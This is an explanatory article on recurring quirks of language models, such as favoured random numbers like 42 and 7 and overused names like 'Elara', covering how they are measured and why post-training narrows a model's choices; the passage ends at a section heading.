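# Recurring quirks of language models: favoured numbers, overused words, and how they are detected and removed

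## What is a quirk of a language model, and how can it be measured?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. A model can write about almost anything, yet it repeatedly uses certain numbers, names and phrases. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls, and it answered 42 in 78% of them. In *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues had Google's gemma-3-12b write 2,000 pieces of creative writing, in which the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text.

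A quirk is an output that a model produces far more often than the task or a human baseline would lead one to expect. Identifying one therefore requires an expected rate. If a model is asked for a random number from 1 to 100, each number should come up in 1% of calls, so 42 came up about 78 times as often as expected. A model's favoured value is the number, letter or string it returns most often when asked for a random one.

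Nobody can work out from first principles how often a word such as "shimmered" should appear in a story, so researchers count how often it appears in a human baseline, a collection of human text that they compare with the model's output. A verbal habit is a word, name, phrase, punctuation mark or sentence pattern that the model uses too often compared with that baseline.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, warn that raw frequency is not enough to identify a quirk, since technical writing has to repeat its terms and a reassuring phrase may suit a personal conversation. They recommend comparing a model's prose with a baseline of human prose that has a similar purpose and audience. The *Antislop* baseline only partly meets this standard. It uses Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books for phrases but a general list of word frequencies for single words,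 and a human novelist would also score high for "shimmered" against a general list.

Another way to get an expected rate is to estimate it from older text. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) counted words in 14 million biomedical abstracts. They projected each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the projection with the actual figure. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected it. This precaution is more important now, because a "human" baseline collected today would contain plenty of model text and make quirks look smaller than they are. According to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed an excess of model-associated vocabulary by the end of 2025. Pew Research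 Center found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of a random sample of webpages from July 2026.

### Repetition, sameness and difference

People who call a model repetitive may mean different things. Sometimes they mean that it repeats itself within one text, as when a story uses the same phrase in every paragraph. Anyone can see this from that text alone.

Sameness across independent answers is harder to notice, because no single answer shows it. For example, naming a heroine Elara is a problem only when the name appears in a large share of the stories people request. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and scored how close in meaning the answers to each request were. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same.

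That figure also needs to be compared with an expected rate. Answers to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will resemble each other whatever the model does. Jiang and colleagues describe the low figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often. The model answers are therefore still more alike than this stricter baseline, though by less than the first figure suggests. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests.

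Models also differ from one another in the words they use. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that the researcher Rudnicka compared texts about diabetes and found that ChatGPT's used "glucose" where Gemini's used "blood sugar". In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the output of five chat models. It identified the source of new texts correctly 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy hardly fell when they shuffled the words of each text, so much of the signal lies in which words a model uses. This is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that different models often give similar answers, because two models can both compare time to a river but word the comparison differently.

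Favoured values and most verbal habits are choices that recur across independent answers, and many are specific to one model or one family of models.

### How a model produces text

A language model works in tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

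pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting by which the program divides the logits before sampling. The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next position.

Suppose the text so far is "Time is a" and only three tokens can come next: "river" with a logit of 2, "thief" with 1 and "mirror" with 0. The temperature changes their probabilities as follows.

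| Temperature | "river" | "thief" | "mirror" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but it never changes their order: "river" stays in front at every setting.

Most systems can also exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "river" and "thief" together reach 91%, so "mirror" is excluded and the other two rise to 73% and 27%. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. These settings affect a model's prose less than one might expect. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five temperatures the same model had used to produce a text, and it was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

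A program can also skip the random draw and always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. A related method, beam search, keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable longer passage. Early models often fell into loops under these methods. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Under beam search, the continuation ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. They found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of another, which keeps the loop going. They proposed top-p sampling as a remedy.

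Looping still happens. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model that works through problems in writing before it answers, looped in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics under greedy decoding. But researchers now mostly study quirks that occur in fluent text at ordinary settings, where the old remedies help little. Paech and colleagues point out that a sampling rule that blocks phrases already present in the current text stops loops but cannot catch a phrase that occurs once in each of a thousand separate stories.

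### From base model to assistant

The logits come out of training, which has several stages. The first produces a base model, trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then make it an assistant through post-training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, which people or other models may have written.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked better, and makes the better kind more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method.
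- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and each one receives a score, the reward signal. Training then shifts the model towards answers that score higher.

Developers train models differently, and some skip stages. To find out where a quirk comes from, researchers need versions of the model from before and after a training stage, but companies seldom release these for their strongest systems. Most such comparisons therefore use smaller open models. OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is especially useful because its developers released a version from every stage.

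### Three measures

The overuse ratio is the frequency of a pattern in model text divided by its frequency in the human baseline. If a word occurs 60 times in a million words of model text and 3 times in a million words of human text, its overuse ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 means no overuse.

The ratio brings out rare patterns but can miss common ones. Kobak and colleagues illustrate this with two words. One rises from 0.1% of abstracts to 1%, a ratio of 10 but a gain of only 0.9 percentage points. The other rises from 50% to 60%, a ratio of just 1.2 but a gain of 10 percentage points. They therefore report the gap alongside the ratio. "Elara" is an extreme case. Its ratio of 85,513 is possible only because human text hardly ever contains the name, and is a poor guide to how often a reader will see it.

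Total variation distance compares two whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

For example, suppose a loaded die is thrown 60 times. Faces one to four come up 5 times each, five comes up 10 times and six comes up 30 times, where a fair die would average 10 for each face. The differences are 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 and 20, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, and dividing by the 60 throws gives a distance of 0.33. This means a third of the throws would have to land on a different face to match the fair die's average. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they have no overlap.

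*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) tested language models by requesting a random number from 1 to 30 and measuring how far their answers were from a uniform distribution. The distances covered nearly the whole possible range. The base version of OLMo-2-7B was only 0.063 from uniform, while the post-trained gemma-3-4b was at 0.966, almost exactly the distance of a program that gives the same number every time.

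Entropy measures, in bits, how unpredictable a choice is:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair die has an entropy of 2.58 bits. The loaded die has 2.13 bits, which makes it about as unpredictable as a fair die with 4.4 faces. A die that always lands on six has an entropy of zero. Entropy does not depend on which outcome is most common, so a die loaded towards two instead of six would have the same entropy. Entropy is therefore most useful alongside the favoured value.

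### Why a single answer proves nothing

If a model is asked for a random number from 1 to 100 and returns 42, that single answer is almost no evidence of a quirk, because a fair generator also returns 42 once in a hundred tries. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six current systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49. Any one ticket looks as random as another, but over 200 separate calls, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna produced only eight different tickets, and 101 of its answers were the same: 7, 14, 22, 31, 38, 46. With fair draws, the chance of even one repeated ticket in 200 is about 1 in 700. Żatuchin did not rule out that some providers store answers and return them for repeated requests, so the result applies to the services and not necessarily to the models themselves.

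Small samples can also make a fair source look biased, because chance alone makes them uneven. In the 26 draws of the Polish lottery between June and August 1999, the number 44 never came up. The average total variation distance from uniform is about 0.11 for a fair die thrown 60 times, and falls to about 0.01 after some 6,000 throws. The loaded die would stay near 0.33 however many times it was thrown. Żatuchin dealt with this by simulating 20,000 sets of fair tickets for each sample size and comparing every system with those. Ansari avoided the problem by computing the probability of each number directly from the model's scores, which is possible only when those scores are accessible.

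The samples also have to be independent. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models on 15 target distributions, asking first for 1,000 random values in a single reply and then for one value in each of 1,000 separate requests. With single replies, the median model passed a statistical test on 7% of the distributions. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. Within one reply, a model can choose later values to balance earlier ones, so a long list may hide a favoured value that separate requests would reveal.

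The results from even a large independent sample apply only to the prompt wording that produced them. When Żatuchin asked xAI's Grok 4.5 for "six different random numbers", its most common combination made up 8% of the answers, compared with 72% when the request was for "six lottery numbers".

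## Which numbers do models choose when asked for a random one?

When asked for a random number from 1 to 5, most models return 3, and from 1 to 10 most return 7. From 1 to 100 the most common answer varies by model, with 37, 42, 47, 53 and 73 each the most common for at least one.

### Early tests

In April 2024 the data company Gramener published *LLMs have favorites numbers*, an informal test of three commercial models at temperatures from 0 to 1. When asked for a number from 0 to 100, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo most often returned 47, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku most often returned 42, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro most often returned 72. All three seldom returned single digits, multiples of 5 or repeated digits such as 33, and often returned numbers ending in 7. Six months earlier, an experiment by LenioLabs had found that GPT-3.5's favourite was 42. A model update or a difference in the prompts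 could explain the change.

*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) reports a much larger test of 75,600 calls, with 100 separate calls for each combination of six models, three ranges, seven languages and six temperatures. When asked in Spanish for a number from 1 to 5, every model answered 3 most often. None answered 1, and only DeepSeek-R1 ever answered 5, in about 1% of calls. For 1 to 10, the usual answer was 7, which made up about 80% of all answers from GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0. For 1 to 100, the most popular numbers were 37, 42, 47 and 73. Only DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 chose numbers below 20 or above 90, and they seldom did.

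Because 100 calls are too few to cover 100 numbers, Coronado-Blázquez repeated one part of the test with 1,000 calls to GPT-4o-mini. At a temperature of 0.8, the first 100 calls had produced 8 different numbers, and 1,000 calls produced 10. A fair generator would produce about 63 different numbers in 100 calls and almost certainly all 100 in 1,000.

The language of the request made a large difference. At the highest temperature, 7 made up the following shares of Gemini 2.0's answers for the range 1 to 10:

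| Language of the request | Share of answers that were 7 |
|---|---|
| English | 100% |
| Hindi | 92% |
| Russian | 80% |
| French | 57% |
| Spanish | 54% |
| Japanese | 34% |

Sometimes the favourite number changed with the language of the request. DeepSeek-R1 preferred 5 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian. Answers also differed between products. For the range 1 to 5, the Gemini app tended to answer 3 in Spanish and 4 in English, but Coronado-Blázquez got different results through Google's programming interface.

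### GPT-4o's 42, and a test of fairness

Jang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on random choices other than a number from 1 to 100, again making 200 separate calls for each. They then repeated the test for three of the requests, this time with a prompt that named the model's most frequent answer and forbade it.

| Request | Favoured value | Share | New favourite when forbidden | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
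| Whole number, 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 37 | 52% |
| Whole number, 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 3 | 71% |
| Letter, A to Z | G | 47% | K | 16% |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | not tested | |

GPT-4o never gave an answer it had been told to avoid, but when choosing numbers it mostly switched to another favourite. Its choices of letters were more varied. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random decimal between 0 and 1, all the answers fell between 0.27 and 0.76.

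A chi-square test shows how unlikely such results are under fair draws. It compares the number of times each outcome occurred, O, with the number expected, E:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

With 200 calls and 100 possible numbers, a fair generator would choose each number twice on average. The model chose 42 in 155 calls (77.5%), which adds (155 − 2)² / 2 = 11,704.5 to the chi-squared statistic. The 85 numbers that never came up add 2 each, or 170 in total, and the other 14 bring the statistic to 11,971. A fair generator would average 99 and exceed about 148 only once in a thousand tests.

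The chi-square total tests only whether the draws could be fair. It is a poor measure of how biased a model is because it grows with the number of calls. If GPT-4o gave the same shares over 2,000 calls, the total would be ten times as large. The share of the favoured value and the number of different answers are easier to compare between models.

### Newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, released in 2024. Jang and colleagues also asked five other models for a random number from 1 to 100, again 200 times each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. Llama 3.3 70B gave only four different numbers, and Gemini 3 Flash only eight.

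OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came closest to a fair generator. In 200 answers, it gave 59 different numbers, and its most common, 73, came up 22 times (11%). A fair generator would give about 87 different numbers in 200 draws, and its most common would usually come up six or seven times. The count for 73 alone adds 200 to the chi-square total, and a fair generator's entire total would be that high less than once in a thousand tests. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for a number from 1 to 5, with equal chances, it gave its most common answer 46% of the time instead of 20%.

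In the widest survey, *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) put ten short requests to 165 models in four languages. The requests included random numbers, letters, colours, animals and cities, and a coin flip. Across all combinations of model, request and language, the median share of the most common answer was 71%, and the median entropy was 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. A uniformly random choice from 1 to 100 has 6.64 bits. That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Bruckner made at most 30 calls per combination at the main temperature setting, and 30 answers can have an entropy of at most 4.9 bits, even if all differ.

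The Chinese technology writer 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *AI说不出的随机数，成了鉴别套壳大模型最好的照妖镜*, reported some of Bruckner's results for individual models. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 calls, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly answered 53. The Llama result agrees with Jang and colleagues' test of the same model. The two tests agree less closely for GPT-4o. It often chose 42 in both, but in Bruckner's test 42 was joint most common with 37 and 57.

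Bruckner's survey measured immediate answers, so it left out models that always reason before answering, including some flagship systems. In a more recent but informal test, Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* (November 2026), 40 fresh copies of one Claude model all answered 37.

The table lists favoured values for a random number from 1 to 100. The 2024 test also allowed 0.

| Model | Favoured value | Share of answers | Source and date |
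|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47 | not stated | *LLMs have favorites numbers*, April 2024 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | not stated | *LLMs have favorites numbers*, April 2024 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 72 | not stated | *LLMs have favorites numbers*, April 2024 |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | Jang and colleagues, July 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | Jang and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | Jang and colleagues, July 2026 |
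| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | Jang and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | Jang and colleagues, July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | Jang and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Qwen3-Max | 42 | 100% | 数字生命卡兹克, July 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | most | 数字生命卡兹克, July 2026 |
| A Claude model | 37 | 100% | Artificial Wasteland, November 2026 |

The prompts differed between tests, so small differences in share mean little. Several models released after GPT-4o are more predictable than it is, so there is no steady trend towards fairer number choices.

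### Smaller ranges

Models agree much more when the range is small. Ansari computed the favourites of post-trained open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 33 combinations of model and prompt format. When the range was 1 to 5, 3 was the favourite in 30 combinations, and when it was 1 to 10, 7 was the favourite in 28. Commercial models also favour 7. The advertising consultancy Springboards asked three leading models for a number from 1 to 10 a hundred times each, according to Ian Leslie's newsletter The Ruffian. GPT answered 7 in 92 cases, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100.

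For 1 to 30, the agreement is weaker. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude… pourquoi les IA choisissent-elles si souvent le nombre 17 ?*, Imperatrice (2026) reports that all three tend to choose 17. In Ansari's main comparison, 17 was the favourite of seven of 15 post-trained models, while 14 and 15 were the favourites of three each. For 1 to 100, the most common favourite in Ansari's data was 42. The number 73 was the favourite in six of the 33 combinations, 47 in two and 37 in one.

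### Other distributions, and the order of the options

A request for a random number can specify that some values should be more likely than others. Zhao and colleagues tested models on 15 distributions, including a biased coin, a bell curve and several less familiar shapes. When asked for all the values in one reply, the median model passed only one of the 15 (7%), and the best model passed six. A real random generator would pass nearly all of them, because the test rejects a source that follows the distribution correctly only about 1% of the time.

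When asked for each number in a separate request, the models failed to produce even uniformly distributed decimals between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's answers would have to move to match the target distribution. The distance was at least 0.15 for every model, and for three models it was more than 0.25, which is the distance for a program that always answers 0.5.

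In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found similar failures in newer systems. They asked two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro for a whole number from 0 to 9, each with equal probability. For every model, the probability that a fair generator would produce counts at least as uneven as those observed (the p-value) was below 10⁻²³⁴. These models reasoned in writing before they answered, so the failure is not limited to immediate replies. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3 answered 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

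When asked for values from a bell curve centred on 0, where values near 0 should be the most common, Qwen3-14B most often gave values about half a standard deviation above or below 0.

Gu and colleagues also found that a model's favourite can depend on an option's position in the prompt. When they asked models to choose with equal probability from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models chose "up" most often. When they changed the order to "up, down, left, right, fire", the models favoured "left" and "right". The favoured options were third or fourth in both lists, so the preference was at least partly for a position rather than a word. A test that always lists the options in the same order cannot distinguish between these two kinds of preference.

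### Figures in invented data

People also ask models to make up data, such as the ages or heights of imaginary people, without mentioning random numbers. In one such test, Zhao and colleagues asked six models for 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, one per request. They specified in the prompt that the heights should follow a bell curve with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm.

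The average heights were close to the target, between 171 and 173 cm, but the spread was far too small. The standard deviation was 5.6 cm for DeepSeek V3.2, 3.0 cm for GPT-4o and only 0.9 cm for Llama 3.3, whose imaginary people were nearly all the same height.

The prompt asked for coats in seven colours in equal numbers, or about 14% each, but the models clearly favoured some colours. Llama 3.3 made 96% of the coats green, and green was also the most common colour for GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-OSS-120B made 54% red. Because the prompt set explicit targets, this task does not show which numbers models choose most often when a user asks for a plausible statistic or a character's age in a story.

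### How people choose

People are also bad at choosing random numbers, and the models' choices resemble theirs in several ways. In 1976 the psychologists Michael Kubovy and Joseph Psotka asked 558 passers-by for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. According to Ansari, when Kubovy and Psotka pooled their results with three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people had chosen 7.

Further experiments described in The Ruffian suggest that people are not drawn to the number 7 itself. When the range was 6 to 15, only 17% chose 7. About the same share chose it from 0 to 9 when the researcher had casually mentioned 7 as an example. When asked for a number in the twenties, 28% chose 27, but only about 15% chose 77 when asked for one in the seventies. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous. The ends and middle of the range look too obvious,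 and even numbers and multiples of 3 look too regular, which leaves 7 between 0 and 9.

The evidence on human choices is less consistent for 1 to 100. Coronado-Blázquez cites a YouTube survey of 200,000 participants in which 7, 37, 73 and 77 were popular and multiples of 10 were the least popular. But Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, found a three-way tie between 5, 67 and 69. Whether people favour 37 and 73 therefore depends on which survey one trusts, and viewers who answer a video about random numbers may not be typical.

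### What imitation explains

Language models could have learned these habits from human text. This would explain why 7 is so common when the range is 1 to 10, and why most models avoid the ends of a range. In Ansari's data, post-trained models almost never returned the lowest or highest number. They also leaned towards odd numbers between 1 and 100 in 27 of 33 combinations, even after Ansari removed multiples of 5 and each model's favourite number from the comparison.

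The models hardly ever returned multiples of 10. Ansari points out that Kubovy and Psotka's account does not predict this, but people in the YouTube survey also avoided these numbers, so the models may be imitating people.

Models are more likely to reproduce the numbers people write when they discuss or make random choices than the most frequent numbers in text overall. The popularity of 42 fits this explanation, since it is the answer to the ultimate question of life in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Coronado-Blázquez argues that small numbers are especially common in ordinary writing, so a model that copied overall frequency would often answer 1 and would not produce this pattern.

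In one case, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning went through more than 30 numbers, included a comment that 42 was possibly "too cliché", and ended with 43. This resembles the human wish to avoid an obvious answer. But Coronado-Blázquez found that the number DeepSeek-R1 chose in its reasoning often differed from the one it returned, so the reasoning is weak evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

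Other results fit less well with the idea that models imitate human choices. If they did, the account of human choice implies they should avoid the middle of a range, but Ansari found almost no sign of this. DeepSeek V3.2's favourite number from 1 to 100 was 1, an endpoint.

Models also lean towards larger numbers than people do. Most of the models Coronado-Blázquez tested favoured the upper half of the range from 1 to 100, whereas the random numbers people gave Nelson averaged 46.9. The difference may extend to stated preferences. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), five models consistently preferred larger numbers, while the favourite numbers of Nelson's participants averaged 30.7. This comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different sets of numbers.

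Imitation does not explain why models are so much more predictable than people, either. A model that matched human choices would answer 7 in about 28% of calls, not 90% or more. It also does not explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 always returns 47 while Llama 3.3 usually returns 53, since both learned from large collections of human text. Base models learn from such text too, yet several spread their answers almost evenly, which suggests that much of the concentration comes from post-training.

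## Why do models fail to choose at random?

A language model computes practically the same logits every time it processes the same text. Randomness enters only when the program draws a token, and Gu and colleagues point out that this step is external to the model. The draw correctly follows the model's probabilities, so a coin flip is fair only if "heads" and "tails" are equally probable, and a choice from 1 to 5 is fair only if all five digits are.

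When an answer is longer than one token, the model needs the right probabilities at several steps. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, so the choice depends on the second. For a decimal such as 0.3708, the probabilities have to be right at every step.

### How far the probabilities are from fair

Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o prompts that stated a target distribution, such as A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. They then read the probabilities of the possible answers through OpenAI's programming interface. These reveal the gap between the two highest logits, because the softmax formula implies:

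p(A) / p(B) = exp((u(A) − u(B)) / T)

At a temperature of 1, a model splits its answers 70/30 between A and B if their logits differ by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. In GPT-4o, the gaps ranged from 3.75 to over 16. A gap of 14 makes A about 1.2 million times as likely as B. A higher temperature shrinks that ratio, but a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 16.5 (14 / ln(7/3)), and the interface allowed at most 2. At a temperature of 2, the ratio is e⁷, so B would still come up only once in about 1,100 calls.

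The table shows the measured gaps and the temperature that would give the top two answers the right ratio.

| Target distribution | Gap between the top two logits | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.75 | 7.3 |
| 1 and 5 with 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 9.21 | none is high enough |
| Two options: 70%, 30% | 14.75 | 17.4 |
| Five options: 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | over 16 | over 55 |

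No temperature can produce the 50/50 split, because dividing two unequal logits by the same number never makes them equal.

The prompt affected GPT-4o's answers, but the model treated a request for a random draw much like a request for the most likely outcome. When Jang and colleagues swapped the two percentages in the 70/30 prompt, it went from answering A in all 200 calls to answering B in all 200. When they asked for 1 or 5 with equal chances, it kept to those two values but returned 1 every time. Stating the distribution made the problem worse. The gap between A and B was 6.5 without it and more than twice as large with it.

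Some newer models are less extreme. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer to the 70/30 request in 77% of calls, close to the correct 70%. But when the target was 50%, 30% and 20%, it gave its most common answer in 94.5% of calls.

### Why changing the temperature does not help

Gu and colleagues tried to correct the sampling of Qwen3 models by changing the temperature. They tested seven settings from 0 to 2 and then five more, up to 10. Higher temperatures brought the answers closer to the target distribution, but the models failed the statistical tests at every setting. When the target was a bell curve, the best p-value at temperatures up to 2 was about 0.00000007. At the extreme settings, the models often failed to put their answer in the required format and returned enormous numbers more often. Changing top-p and top-k did not fix the problem either.

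Adjusting the temperature cannot fix a model that ranks the wrong answer first, because temperature never changes which tokens are more likely than others. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, to flip a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time. The model gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

For 27 targets with few possible outcomes, Arabi and colleagues computed the model's probabilities exactly, so sampling noise did not contribute to the error. The median total variation distance from the target was 0.37. In a separate test on 100 targets, they used the correct distribution to choose the best temperature for each one, but this removed only 19% of the error.

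### Where the peaks come from

To find out whether post-training causes the problem, Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions. They used five targets: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven distributions over five options. Each model answered 200 times per target. The table gives the mean total variation distance.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
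|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

With 200 draws per target, a perfect sampler would average about 0.04 on this test. A program that always returned a single most likely answer would score 0.54, the same as the post-trained Qwen model.

The Mistral model's distance more than doubled after post-training, even though its developer describes that post-training as supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. The effect therefore does not depend on that kind of reinforcement learning.

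The released versions of OLMo-2 show the effect stage by stage:

| OLMo-2 version | Mean distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After preference training (DPO) | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Each stage made sampling worse, and most of the decline came in the first two. Because each stage builds on the one before, the figures don't show what preference training or reinforcement learning would do alone.

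Not all further training seems to have this effect. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developer made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens that were not instructions and answers. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

Another possible explanation is that the models received different prompts. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so Jang and colleagues showed them three example questions with answers, while the post-trained models received an ordinary chat request. To remove this difference, they used the same prompt to test versions of the base model to which they had added different proportions of the change made by post-training. They calculated this change by subtracting the base model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from those of the post-trained model.

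| Share of the change added | Distance, OLMo-2 (supervised fine-tuning only) | Distance, Qwen2.5 | Probability of Qwen2.5's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 0.236 | 0.198 | 59% |
| 25% | 0.234 | 0.248 | 61% |
| 50% | 0.254 | 0.291 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.274 | 0.379 | 70% |
| 100% (released model) | 0.317 | 0.459 | 85% |
| 125% | 0.410 | 0.519 | 95% |

Applying more of the weight change from post-training almost always made sampling worse, and going beyond the released model made it worse still. This is the strongest evidence that post-training itself narrows the model's choices, since only the weights differed. The prompt format seems to matter too, because the post-trained Qwen model scored 0.459 in this test and 0.540 with a chat request.

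Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models by directly reading the probabilities the models gave to the digits 0 to 9. They switched off written reasoning, so the models had to answer at once. The last column shows distances from uniform, calculated from the probabilities they report.

| Model | Probability of the most likely digit | Distance from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B, base | 14% | 0.11 |
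| OLMo3-7B-Think | 69% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 14% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 0.77 |

OLMo3-7B-Think gave 3 a probability of 69% and 7 a probability of 15%, which left only 15% for the other eight digits.

All these models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At each size, they collected 1,500 random numbers (0 to 10) from the base model and from each of four post-trained versions. By a chi-square measure, the post-trained versions were at least roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base models. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones throughout, so increasing size does not appear to fix the problem.

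Base models are not good random number generators either. Post-training usually makes this weakness much worse, but it does not create it. In Jang and colleagues' test, all three base models missed both of the uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30. The post-trained Llama model came closer to the 70/30 target than its base version did, missing by 0.02 rather than 0.15.

How badly a post-trained model fails also depends on the prompt. According to *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi-k2.5 chose almost uniformly between −10 and 10 when asked in English, but its choices collapsed completely when asked in Chinese.

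### Post-training selects a peak that already exists

West and Potts found that 7 was already the most common answer from the Llama base models, though by a much smaller margin than in the post-trained models. This suggests that post-training amplifies preferences that models learn from ordinary text.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested this idea on 15 random choices, including dice rolls, prime numbers and several ranges of whole numbers. They used every training stage of OLMo-2 and of Tulu 3, a post-trained model built on Llama 3.1. For each choice, they started the model's answer with one of 100 phrases, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers per phrase.

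The base models' answers depended heavily on the phrase: one might produce a peak at 7 and another a peak at 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the phrase hardly mattered, and all 100 distributions looked much like one that the base model had produced for a particular phrase. Preference training and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the main peaks of that distribution. By the end, these peaks held about 1.4 times as much probability as in the base model for OLMo-2, and 1.3 times as much for Tulu 3.

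Samanta and colleagues picked the matching distribution after the fact, as the closest of 100, so a fairly good match was easy to find. That selection does not explain as easily the later concentration on the distribution's peaks, which appeared in most of the tasks, though not for numbers from 1 to 500. Their method cannot yet predict which of a base model's many distributions fine-tuning will select, so it does not explain why one company's model settles on 47 and another's on 53.

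### Why training would favour a single answer

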